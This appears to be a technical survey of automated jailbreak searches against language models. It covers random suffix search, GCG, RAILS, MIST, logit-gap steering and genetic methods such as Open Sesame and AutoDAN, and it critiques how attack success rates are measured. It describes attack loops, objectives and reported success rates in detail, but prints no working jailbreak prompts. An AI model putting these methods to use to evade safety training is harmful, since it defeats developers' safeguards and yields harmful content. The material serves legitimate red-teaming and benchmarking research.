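# Gradient-free automated jailbreak search: the main methods and how their success is measured

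## What a jailbreak search does and what a success rate counts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak search is a program that looks for such prompts. It rewrites a harmful request, sends the new version to the model, checks the answer, and repeats this until a version works or the budget runs out. Researchers use these searches to test a model's safeguards. They usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the attack worked.

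Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of the next token as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ). The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities for each of its tokens. Unless the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

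A model trained only on web text will continue almost any prompt, including harmful ones, so developers add safety training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes the usual method as fine-tuning on example answers, often followed by reinforcement learning from people's judgments of which answers are better. The model learns to recognise and decline harmful requests, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) calls this a refusal mechanism.

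### From hand-written templates to automated search

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. They asked the model to play a character with no rules, wrapped the request in a story, or claimed to have administrator rights. Many of these jailbreaks were templates, reusable texts with a slot for any request, and users shared the good ones on websites such as Jailbreak Chat. Such templates are unreliable. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested the most popular one from that site. It worked on 90% of their requests against the open model Vicuna but on none against Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against that template because it was well known.

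Writing prompts by hand is also slow, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that human testers cannot cover the range of situations a deployed model will meet. Early attempts to automate the job mostly failed. An attacker can change each pixel of an image slightly and see how a classifier's output shifts, but can only replace a token with a different one or leave it alone. There are also too many combinations to try them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

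In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's gradients to choose replacement tokens for a suffix placed after the request. Searches that need no gradients followed in September and October 2023: a genetic algorithm by Raz Lapid and colleagues; GPTFuzzer, which mutates hand-written templates; AutoDAN, another genetic method; and PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts to attack another.

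Chao and colleagues put the common task in one line. Given a target model LLM, a request G and a judge, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

P can be a sequence of tokens of any length, readable or not. The judge is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether the response counts as a success. Because the judge is part of the definition, changing it changes which prompts qualify as jailbreaks.

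### What the attacker can see

An attacker who holds the model's weights has what researchers call white-box access and can compute gradients, numbers that estimate how the output would shift if a given part of the input changed. The attacker can use gradients to identify promising swaps before trying any of them.

An attacker without the model's weights may still see the probabilities that the model gives to its output tokens. This is called probability access or grey-box access, which *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) defines as access to token-level log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) but not to parameters or gradients. The probabilities let the attacker tell which of two refused prompts came closer to working. If a change to the prompt raises the chance that the response opens with an agreeing word from 0.1% to 0.2%, the attacker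 can see that the new prompt is better, even though both will almost certainly get a refusal.

An attacker with text-only access can send prompts and read the replies, but can't see anything else of the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses "black-box" in this strict sense, which excludes access to weights, gradients and logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities).

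Many papers use "black-box" more loosely, and AutoDAN is the most confusing case. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey which has only two levels of access, classes AutoDAN as black-box. Yet it describes AutoDAN as ranking prompts by the log-likelihood of the response, which text alone does not provide, and it counts attacks that use output logits as white-box. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also classes AutoDAN as black-box, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* calls it white-box.

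Random search over suffix tokens is also classified inconsistently. Yi and colleagues discuss it under gradient-based attacks, though it computes no gradient. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* calls it grey-box, and the JailbreakBench leaderboard labels it "Logprob access", separately from white-box and black-box entries. The leaderboard's label is the most useful because it names the signal the search uses. A search that depends on probabilities cannot run directly against a service that returns only text, even if the paper's title describes it as black-box.

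### The loop

Underneath, the methods are much alike. Each of them runs some version of this loop:

1. Choose a seed, meaning the prompt or template to start from. It may be the plain request, a hand-written template or a survivor from an earlier round.
2. Mutate it. The change can be as small as one swapped token or as large as a complete rephrasing.
3. Query the target model with the new candidate.
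4. Score what comes back.
5. Keep the candidate for further work, or discard it.
6. Stop if the attack has succeeded or the budget is gone; otherwise return to the first step.

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this observation in software. It rebuilds 11 published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable part: a selector that picks the seed, a mutator that changes it, a constraint that discards unpromising candidates, and an evaluator that scores the response. Not every attack needs all four. PAIR has no selector or constraint. TAP, a branching variant of PAIR, saves queries with a constraint that discards candidates that have strayed from the topic of the request.

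The real differences lie in what a method changes and what tells it that a change was a good one.

| Method | What it mutates | What guides the search | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | A few tokens of a suffix | Log-probability of an agreeing first token | Probabilities |
| AutoDAN | Words, sentences and paragraphs of a whole prompt | Log-likelihood of the response | Probabilities |
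| GPTFuzzer | Hand-written templates | A classifier's verdicts on responses | Text only |
| PAIR | The whole prompt, through an attacker model | Earlier attempts and a judge model's scores | Text only |
| TAP | The whole prompt, in several branches | A judge model's scores, plus the off-topic filter | Text only |
| Best-of-N | Characters of the request | Nothing; each variant is a fresh random draw | Text only |

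Best-of-N keeps nothing from a failed attempt, so its loop is only mutating, querying and checking. The other methods all try to learn from failure, which requires access to probabilities, a classifier, or extra calls to an attacker model.

Stopping rules also vary, even for a single method. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with 30 parallel streams of up to three rounds, or at most 90 prompts per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used three streams of up to three rounds, or at most nine prompts. In the study by He and colleagues, PAIR could make up to 100 queries and stopped at the first success. Nguyen and colleagues also ran AutoDAN for 100 optimisation steps and then submitted one final response per request for judgment. A paper can report the result of any of these setups as its ASR.

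### Counting successes

The simplest case has one response per request. Take n requests, and let Jᵢ be 1 if the judge accepts the response to request i and 0 if it does not. Then

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

A search usually gets more than one attempt. Let sᵢ(K) be 1 if the judge accepts at least one of the first K responses to request i, and 0 if it rejects them all. Then

ASR@K = (s₁(K) + s₂(K) + … + sₙ(K)) / n

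Nguyen and colleagues use this definition, as do He and colleagues, who write B (for budget) instead of K. ASR@K is a share of requests, so an ASR@100 of 80% means that 80% of requests produced a harmful response at least once in 100 attempts. The share of all responses that were harmful could be below 1%.

Some papers divide by the number of prompts rather than the number of requests. Yi and colleagues define ASR as successful jailbreak prompts over all jailbreak prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a given request, as the share of test prompts that elicit the behaviour. Counting by prompt and counting by request can give very different results. If an attack tries ten prompts on each of ten requests, and exactly one works for each request, its success rate is 10% by prompt and 100% by request.

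The meaning of K also varies between papers. For He and colleagues, K counts every response the target model generates, including refusals, blocked replies and responses from the attack's warm-up. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, PAIR could generate nine responses per request, but only its three final revisions could be judged. Another attack, based on rewriting, could generate 25, of which five could be judged. A reader who sees only "best of three" or "best of five" would underestimate how often those attacks had queried the model.

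ASR@K can never fall as K grows, because a request stays in the count once an attack on it has succeeded. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), for example, reports that its attack's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 rises from 14% with five queries per request to 31% with 40.

### What repetition does on its own

Part of any such rise needs no cleverness from the attack. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is

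1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues work this out for p = 0.01, where a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, even though the prompts have not improved. PAIR could try at most 90 prompts per request in Chao and colleagues' setup, so budgets of this size are ordinary.

The formula describes a single request, but a test set contains both easy and hard ones. If half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half can never succeed, the average p is still 0.01, but ASR@90 is about 42%, and the success rate cannot exceed 50% however many attempts are made. The formula also assumes that attempts do not influence each other. This assumption fits Best-of-N fairly well, but not PAIR or a genetic algorithm, where each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones and p may rise or stall as the search continues.

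Repeating an attack also requires some randomness to be useful. If the target model always picks the most likely token, sending the same prompt again should return the same answer. He and colleagues run their target models this way, so a hand-written attack with eight fixed templates runs out of new prompts after eight queries. Random mutation avoids this by making each attempt a new prompt.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks. If its errors are independent and the attack gets 90 harmless responses to each request, the judge will wrongly count about 60% of the requests as successes. Nguyen and colleagues warn in general terms that picking the best of many responses can amplify false positives.

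They also ran an experiment that comes close to the pure case. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with the wording unchanged and no attack, and sampled 100 responses to each at temperature 0.8, their software's default randomness setting. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three of their judges. With 100, it was 100% under refusal matching, which accepts any response that contains no phrase from a list of refusals. It was 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. A rough manual check gave about 42%.

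Repeating each request was enough to take a model from no apparent failures to failures on about half the requests. The exact figure is less reliable, because some of the accepted responses were incoherent text with words from the request scattered through it, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the rise is an artefact of sampling. Solving the formula for p, given 50% success after 100 tries, yields about 0.7%, but this is valid only if every request is equally hard. The experiment does provide a baseline, since an attack that uses 100 queries per request should beat 100 queries of the plain request. Comparing the attack with a single plain query credits it with gains that repetition alone could produce.

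### The test sets

Three collections of requests turn up again and again in this literature.

The GCG paper introduced AdvBench, describing it as 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. *SEMA* (2026) notes that the released file holds 520 instructions. Jailbreak papers mostly use the instructions, which are short and cover topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous or illegal acts. A subset of 50 instructions, without duplicates or near-duplicates, remains the most common benchmark for black-box attacks, according to *For Research Purpose Only* (2026).

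HarmBench has 510 requests: 200 standard ones like those in AdvBench, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 for tuning attacks and defences and keep 410 for testing. Many papers on text attacks, including *SEMA* and *Fair ASR*, use only the standard requests.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so researchers can check whether a defence works by refusing everything. Chao and colleagues wrote 55% of the harmful requests themselves and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so results on the three sets are not fully independent.

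Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared the requests in the full AdvBench set pairwise and found that over 45% are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. An attack that works on one of these will probably work on similar requests, so the ASR counts nearly the same success several times. This is a good reason to use the small subset, but with only 50 requests, each one moves the ASR by two percentage points.

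Golchin and Wetter raise a second objection, which also applies to HarmBench. The requests use many alarming words and often state the criminal purpose outright, which real attackers seldom do. A model may refuse them partly because of that wording, in which case a low ASR on the unmodified requests is weak evidence that the model would refuse the same requests in calmer words.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides the missing baseline by running every request both in its original form and under attack. It assumes an attacker who sends one prompt and reads one response, and it leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation.

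## Random search over suffix tokens

Like GCG, random search leaves the request unchanged and looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. It chooses which tokens to try at random, whereas GCG uses gradients to choose them.

### GCG, the gradient baseline

Zou and colleagues designed GCG to find a suffix that makes the model begin its response with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. The idea is that a model that has started to comply will probably continue. They did not target a particular harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to produce one exact text would be no use for other requests. The target includes the restatement because a suffix could produce "Sure" alone by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

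If x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y* is the desired opening, GCG tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

A loss near zero means that the model is almost certain to open with those words.

The obvious way to lower the loss is to try every possible swap of one token and keep the best. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that would take 640,000 runs of the model for a single step. GCG uses gradients to shorten the list:

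1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much swapping it in would lower the loss.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, and run the model on each to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again.

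Zou and colleagues ran 500 of these steps, or 256,000 evaluations. When they tuned a separate suffix for each request, GCG worked on 99% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B. A single suffix tuned on 25 requests did better on Llama-2, working on 84% of 100 requests it had not been tuned on.

GCG needs the weights because its first step computes a gradient, working backwards through the network from the loss to the input tokens. This is impossible through a service that only returns outputs. An attacker can still tune a suffix on open models and try it on a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues tried several such suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked. The success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. In one run, transfer success rose during the first half of the tuning and then fell, even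 though the loss on the open models did not get worse.

### Replacing the gradient with trial and error

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first posted in 2024) describes an attack that puts the request into a hand-written template and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. At each iteration, the program picks a random place in the suffix and replaces a few neighbouring tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary, rather than from a shortlist. It then checks the log-probability that the response will begin with a chosen token, usually "Sure". The program keeps the change if the log-probability has gone up and otherwise returns to the previous suffix.

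The following example, with invented numbers, shows one rejection and one acceptance. Suppose the suffix is five placeholder tokens, A B C D E, and "Sure" has a 0.2% probability of being the first token of the response.

| Suffix tried | Probability of "Sure" | Log-probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0.20% | −6.2 | Starting point |
| A F G D E | 0.15% | −6.5 | Reject; return to A B C D E |
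| A B C H E | 0.50% | −5.3 | Accept; continue from here |

The model would almost certainly refuse all three prompts, and only the log-probabilities distinguish them. Thousands of such steps can raise the probability of "Sure" from a fraction of a percent until it is the most likely first token.

The search runs for up to 10,000 iterations and can restart up to ten times, though one run is usually enough. It varies the number of tokens it changes at a time on a preset schedule. The attack can also use a shortcut called self-transfer, which finds a suffix for an easy request and then starts from that suffix on harder ones. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

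OpenAI began returning log-probabilities in December 2023, but only for the 20 most likely tokens, so the template first has to bring "Sure" into that group. Identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo also returned slightly different log-probabilities, even with the randomness settings fixed, so the program may accept a change that did nothing or reject one that helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this variation made the search less effective but did not stop it.

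### How much of the 100% belongs to the search

The attack reached a 100% success rate on the 50-request subset of AdvBench against many models, including Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored it 10 out of 10. The attack has several parts, and the results for each stage show that the importance of each part varies widely between models.

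| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | Not needed |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | Not needed |
| Mistral-7B (shortened template) | 70% | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
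| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (custom template) | 72% | Not reported | 100% |

On GPT-3.5, the template alone was enough, so random search added nothing. On the Llama models, the template failed by itself and worked only with random search. On GPT-4o, the standard template scored 0% and adding random search barely helped, but a template rewritten for that model scored 72% before any search.

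Success against R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG, also depended on the template. The standard template with search and self-transfer succeeded only 12% of the time, so a test that used no other template would have made R2D2 look safe. A different template, built around an example for the model to imitate, succeeded 90% of the time alone and 100% with search. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore call their attacks adaptive, meaning that a person chooses the components for each model.

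The template's share of the success also depends partly on search. The researchers refined its wording by hand on GPT-3.5 and checked after each change whether the probability of "Sure" went up, which is the same loop as random search except that a person makes the changes.

The 100% figures for Claude models came from an attack that did not use random search. Anthropic did not return log-probabilities, so the attack used a feature that let the user write the beginning of the model's reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a suffix found on GPT-4. When they split the template between the system prompt and the user's message, adding this suffix raised the success rate on Claude 3 Haiku from 0% to 68%, with one attempt per request. On Claude 2.0, the rate was 92% without the suffix and 90% with it, so the template alone accounted for the attack's success.

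These results don't include random search without a template. The zeros for Llama-2 and Llama-3 therefore show that the search was needed in this setup, but not that it would have been enough on its own.

GPT-4, the judge, also helped to choose the winning prompts, since the attack stopped once it gave a response full marks. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran the attack on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench and had a stricter judge, based on Llama-3-70B, check the results. The success rates were still high, at 89% on Vicuna, 90% on Llama-2-7B, 93% on GPT-3.5 and 78% on GPT-4 Turbo. In the same comparison, GCG got 3% on Llama-2-7B, down from its original 56%, and the researchers attribute the drop to the stricter judge.

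These results are for models without an added defence. The attack did not work directly on Llama-2-7B protected by SmoothLLM, a defence that operates while the model is answering. Andriushchenko and colleagues also expect a filter for improbable text to catch the suffixes fairly easily.

### Why an agreeing opening is not enough

Both GCG and random search optimise the start of the response, while the attacker wants the rest of it. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of every complete response that begins that way:

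p(opening | prompt) = Σ p(opening + continuation | prompt)

The sum covers all continuations, including a harmful answer, a change of subject, a joke and a delayed refusal. A search can raise the total by making any of these more likely.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran GCG against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled 800 responses by hand. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By this standard, about 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 almost never refused but usually followed the desired opening with an incomplete or off-topic answer.

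Zhu and colleagues then compared attacks that had reached a low loss with those that had not. Refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and irrelevant answers replaced them, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out a weakness in GCG as an optimiser, they wrote the desired opening into the model's reply and let the model continue. This made the loss zero and eliminated outright refusals, but most responses still failed. This is strong evidence that the objective was at fault, because no search can do better than getting the opening every time.

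A suffix found by random search can make a model say "Sure" without making it answer the harmful request. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that very long suffixes, of about 60 tokens, often led the model to say "Sure" and then answer an unrelated request. Of the suffix lengths they tried on Gemma-7B, 60 tokens had the lowest success rate, but not the lowest average probability of "Sure". On Claude 2.1, where they wrote the opening of the response themselves, some responses repeated the outline that the template asked for without filling it in. GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored these empty answers 10 out of 10.

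The measured success rate depends on how responses are judged. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 93.3% success rate for GCG on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B when responses are judged by tell-tale opening phrases, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judges their meaning.

One remedy is to choose a better target. Zhu and colleagues used models without safety training to generate many candidate openings, then kept those that the model under attack would produce fairly readily and that tended to lead to a full answer. Llama-3, for instance, usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so the standard target was needlessly hard to reach. Changing only the target raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%.

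### RAILS: keeping the candidates that a search throws away

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, introduced RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), which keeps the usual kind of target but changes what happens after the search. RAILS uses no template, so it also helps to answer how well random search works alone, which the previous experiments left open.

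In each round, RAILS makes 1,024 variants of the current suffix by randomly swapping tokens, scores each variant with a combination of two losses, and continues from the best. It runs for 400 to 600 rounds against a single model.

The usual loss, called teacher-forcing loss, is the average negative log-probability of each token in the desired opening, assuming the model has produced all the earlier tokens correctly. This average can mislead because a response that starts with a refusal never reaches the later positions.

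The new one, auto-regressive loss, takes account of what the model would really write if it always picked its likeliest token. For the token at position k,

loss at k = C, if the model has already departed from the desired opening before position k
loss at k = −log p(yₖ | prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), otherwise

where C is a large penalty, set to 100.

Suppose the desired opening has three tokens. With suffix P, the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, but gives a refusal word 0.6 at the first position. With suffix Q, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.55 and 0.55, so the desired token is the most likely one at every position. The teacher-forcing loss is lower for P (0.47) than for Q (0.57), even though P would get a refusal. The auto-regressive loss adds a penalty of 100 at both the second and third positions for P, and no penalty for Q. RAILS gives the auto-regressive loss a weight of 0.9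 and the teacher-forcing loss a weight of 0.1. The teacher-forcing loss presumably helps when no variant gets the first token right, since the auto-regressive loss then gives little information about the later tokens.

Both losses score only the opening of the response, so RAILS also saves every variant it has scored, up to about 614,000 in a run of 600 rounds. At the end it picks 100 of them, 50 with the lowest loss and 50 that were the best in randomly chosen rounds. It includes the second group because the lowest-loss suffixes tend to be near-copies of each other, so if one gets the right opening and then a useless answer, the others probably will too. RAILS generates a full response to each of the 100 prompts and uses a classifier to discard the failures. Up to 20 of the remaining prompts go to the final test, where another classifier decides whether any has succeeded. Mixing the two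 groups raised success at the selection stage from about 78% with loss alone to 86%.

### What the equal-compute test found

Nurlanov and colleagues then took the method apart on Llama-2-7B. Every version, including GCG, had a suffix of 20 tokens and about 250,000 evaluations.

| Version | ASR on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| GCG, one prompt | 45 ± 5% |
| RAILS core search, one prompt | 42 ± 4% |
| RAILS without the auto-regressive loss | 77 ± 1% |
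| RAILS with one final prompt | 78 ± 3% |
| Full RAILS, up to 20 final prompts | 80 ± 2% |

The core search and GCG performed equally well within the margin of error, so gradients gave no measurable advantage at this budget. An attacker with only output probabilities could do about as well as one with the weights. The core search also used no template, so random search alone can jailbreak Llama-2 in a good share of cases.

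Nearly all of the jump from 42% to 80% came from the selection stage, while the auto-regressive loss contributed about three points. The version with one final prompt still involves more than one attempt, because that prompt seems to have come through the same selection stage, which checks the full responses to up to 100 candidates. In a direct attack, the target itself answers those trial prompts. This earlier selection also explains why allowing 20 final prompts added so little.

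Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between the proxy and real harmfulness matters more than access to gradients. The numbers are consistent with that, but GCG also scores about 250,000 candidates during its search, and an attacker could save them and select among them in the same way. The comparison doesn't include this version of GCG, so the 80% and 45% figures compare a search that checks its results with one that does not.

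The headline table lists the best rates RAILS achieved with up to 20 final prompts per request: 90.2% on Llama-2, 92.7% on Llama-3, and 100% on Vicuna, Qwen and Baichuan2. Its figures for the other attacks come from earlier papers, including 43.9% for GCG and 82% for the template-based random search on Llama-2. On Llama-3, the template-based search does better than RAILS, at 95%. All the RAILS percentages are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. If so, 90.2% on Llama-2 means 37 successes, and each request changes the rate by 2.4 points. The 82% and 95% figures do not fit that denominator, so they probably come from a different set of requests.

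### Transfer to closed models

Dropping gradients also makes it easier to optimize one suffix against models with different vocabularies. GCG combines models by summing their gradients for each token, which is straightforward only if the models share a vocabulary. RAILS treats the suffix as text, which each model splits into its own tokens. It then sums the models' losses, giving more weight to models that the suffix has not yet jailbroken. An attacker can therefore tune one suffix on Llama, Vicuna and Qwen together, then use it against a model whose probabilities they have never seen.

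The transfer results were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. GCG's were 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5%, respectively, so the two methods are close on GPT-4 Turbo.

No single set of suffixes achieved all three RAILS figures. The GPT-3.5 and Gemini figures come from suffixes tuned on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen, which scored only 12.2% on GPT-4. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised the GPT-4 result to 22.0% but lowered the GPT-3.5 result to 61.0%. An attacker who didn't know these results would have had to choose one combination or try both. Nurlanov and colleagues take the rise on GPT-4 as confirmation that tuning across vocabularies drives transfer, but it was a rise from five successes to nine out of 41 requests. The evidence is stronger on GPT-3.5, where tuning on a single model gave between 51.2% and 70.7% and tuning on the best combination of three gave 82.9%.

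Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used for tuning, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. Zou and colleagues similarly saw transfer decline late in their GCG run. A search with more freedom or more time fits the peculiarities of one model more closely. All the closed models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

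### Searching without probabilities, and a different target

*MIST* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adapts token search to text-only access. It replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the request with synonyms rather than adding a suffix. Because it can't measure how close a refused prompt was to working, it first substitutes words at random until the model stops refusing. It then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the model still answers. Finally, it tries other synonyms for the words that remain changed, to bring the meaning closer to the original. If a share α of random substitutions gets an answer, the first stage takes 1/α queries on average.

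This search's only feedback is refusal matching, so it too can count an answer as a success when a judge would not. On the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, MIST succeeded on 90% against GPT-4 Turbo by refusal matching and 83% when GPT-4o judged the answers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% and 70%. Without the stage that restores the original words, the Claude rates were 70% and 42%. The model was still answering, but the synonyms had often changed the meaning of the request, so it answered a different question.

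MIST's successful attacks took an average of 23 queries against GPT-4 Turbo and 45 against Claude, and these averages exclude the requests on which it failed. The main comparison includes five other attacks but not the unmodified request sent the same number of times. Zheng and colleagues also left the models' default sampling randomness on, so some of MIST's success may come from repetition.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) returns to probability access but optimises a different quantity. Random search raises the probability of an agreeing word without accounting for the words it competes with. Li and Liu take the logit (raw score) of the likeliest refusal token at the start of the response and subtract the logit of the likeliest agreeing token. This gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so at a gap of 3 the refusal token is about 20 times likelier,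 and at zero the two are equally likely. A suffix can close the gap by making agreement likelier or refusal less likely.

Safety training had widened this gap on at least 97.5% of harmful prompts in each of three model families. Li and Liu's search for short suffixes that close the gap took about as much computation for a whole family as 26,000 runs of the model, or two minutes on one graphics processor. Suffixes found on models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters also worked on models of up to 72 billion in the same family. With eight suffixes to try on each request, success rates ranged from 38% to 96% across 13 models. Suffixes that closed more of the gap generally had higher success rates, but they call this only a check of internal consistency, because their search optimises for closing the gap.

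## Genetic algorithms for suffixes and whole prompts

Random search works on one suffix at a time, so it loses anything useful in the candidates it rejects. A genetic algorithm works on many candidates at once and can combine parts of different ones. Its vocabulary comes from biology:

- The population is the current group of candidates, which may be suffixes or whole prompts.
- Fitness is a score for how well a candidate works.
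- Selection chooses parents from the population, favouring those with high fitness.
- Crossover swaps parts of two parents to make new candidates.
- Mutation changes a candidate at random, as in random search.

Most versions also use elitism, copying a few of the fittest candidates unchanged into the next generation so that a bad swap can't ruin the best result so far.

The following example, with invented scores, shows one generation. The population is three strings of four placeholder tokens.

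| Generation | Candidate | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | Random | 0.2 |
| 1 | E F G H | Random | 0.5 |
| 1 | I J K L | Random | 0.4 |
| 2 | E F G H | Elite, copied unchanged | 0.5 |
| 2 | I J G H | Crossover | 0.6 |
| 2 | E F K M | Crossover, then mutation | 0.3 |

The program first copies E F G H. To choose each parent, it draws two candidates at random and takes the fitter one. Here I J K L beats A B C D in one draw, and E F G H beats it in the other. The program cuts both parents after the second token and swaps their endings, which gives I J G H and E F K L. Mutation then changes L to M. The best score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because one child has the first half of one parent and the second half of the other. Swapping endings works only if a fragment that helps in one candidate still helps next to different text.

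### Open Sesame: a universal suffix from text alone

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used a genetic algorithm to find a single suffix that works on many requests. Their attack has text-only access, so it can't measure the probability of an agreeing opening. It compares the meaning of the reply with that of the desired opening instead:

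fitness(suffix) = average of cos(E(reply), E("Sure, here is a…")) over 50 requests

E is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. This gives the search a graded score, whereas refusal matching gives only a yes or no. The score is rough, though, because two refusals can differ in wording, and so in fitness, without either being closer to an answer.

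The search starts with 10, 20 or 30 suffixes of random tokens and runs for 100 generations. It uses the selection and crossover rules in the example above, and the fittest fifth of the population survives unchanged. Each generation uses a fresh sample of 50 requests, so a surviving suffix's score can go down. The smallest population needs 10 × 50 × 100 = 50,000 queries and the largest needs 150,000. Once the attacker has the suffix, each new request takes one query.

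Lapid and colleagues ran the search on 70% of the AdvBench instructions and tested the best suffix on the other 30%. The average success rate was 94.0% to 95.5% on Vicuna-7B and 97.8% to 98.7% on Llama-2-7B, depending on the embedding model. Population size and suffix length made little difference.

These rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks. Lapid and colleagues also instructed the model to begin with "Sure, here is a" if it knew the answer and with a refusal if it did not. They counted a response as a success if it had that exact opening and none of five refusal phrases. With no suffix, Llama 2 met this standard on 16.3% of requests and Vicuna on only 0.6%. Llama 2's rate suggests that the instruction accounted for some of its successes. The standard also doesn't test whether the rest of the response answers the request. In one of the successes printed in the paper, the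 answer to a request about poisoning turns to pest control.

Genetic suffix search remains an active topic, with *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) among the recent examples.

### AutoDAN: a readable prompt from a hand-written seed

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to whole prompts in ordinary English. It starts with a hand-written jailbreak from the "Do Anything Now" family of role-play prompts, which GPT-4 rewrites in different ways to create the first population. The algorithm then evolves a separate prompt for each request.

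The fitness of a prompt J for a request Q is

S(J) = log p(r | J, Q)

where r is an opening that agrees and restates the request. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. AutoDAN therefore needs the probability of every token in that opening, which a service that reports only the likeliest tokens may not provide. Liu and colleagues call their own tests white-box, which may be one reason why later papers disagree about AutoDAN's access level.

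The search alternates between two levels:

1. At the word level, each word gets the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and the program averages this with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. If prompts with "big" have an average fitness of −12 and "big" scored −16 last time, its new score is −14. If "large" scores −20, the program may change "large" to "big".
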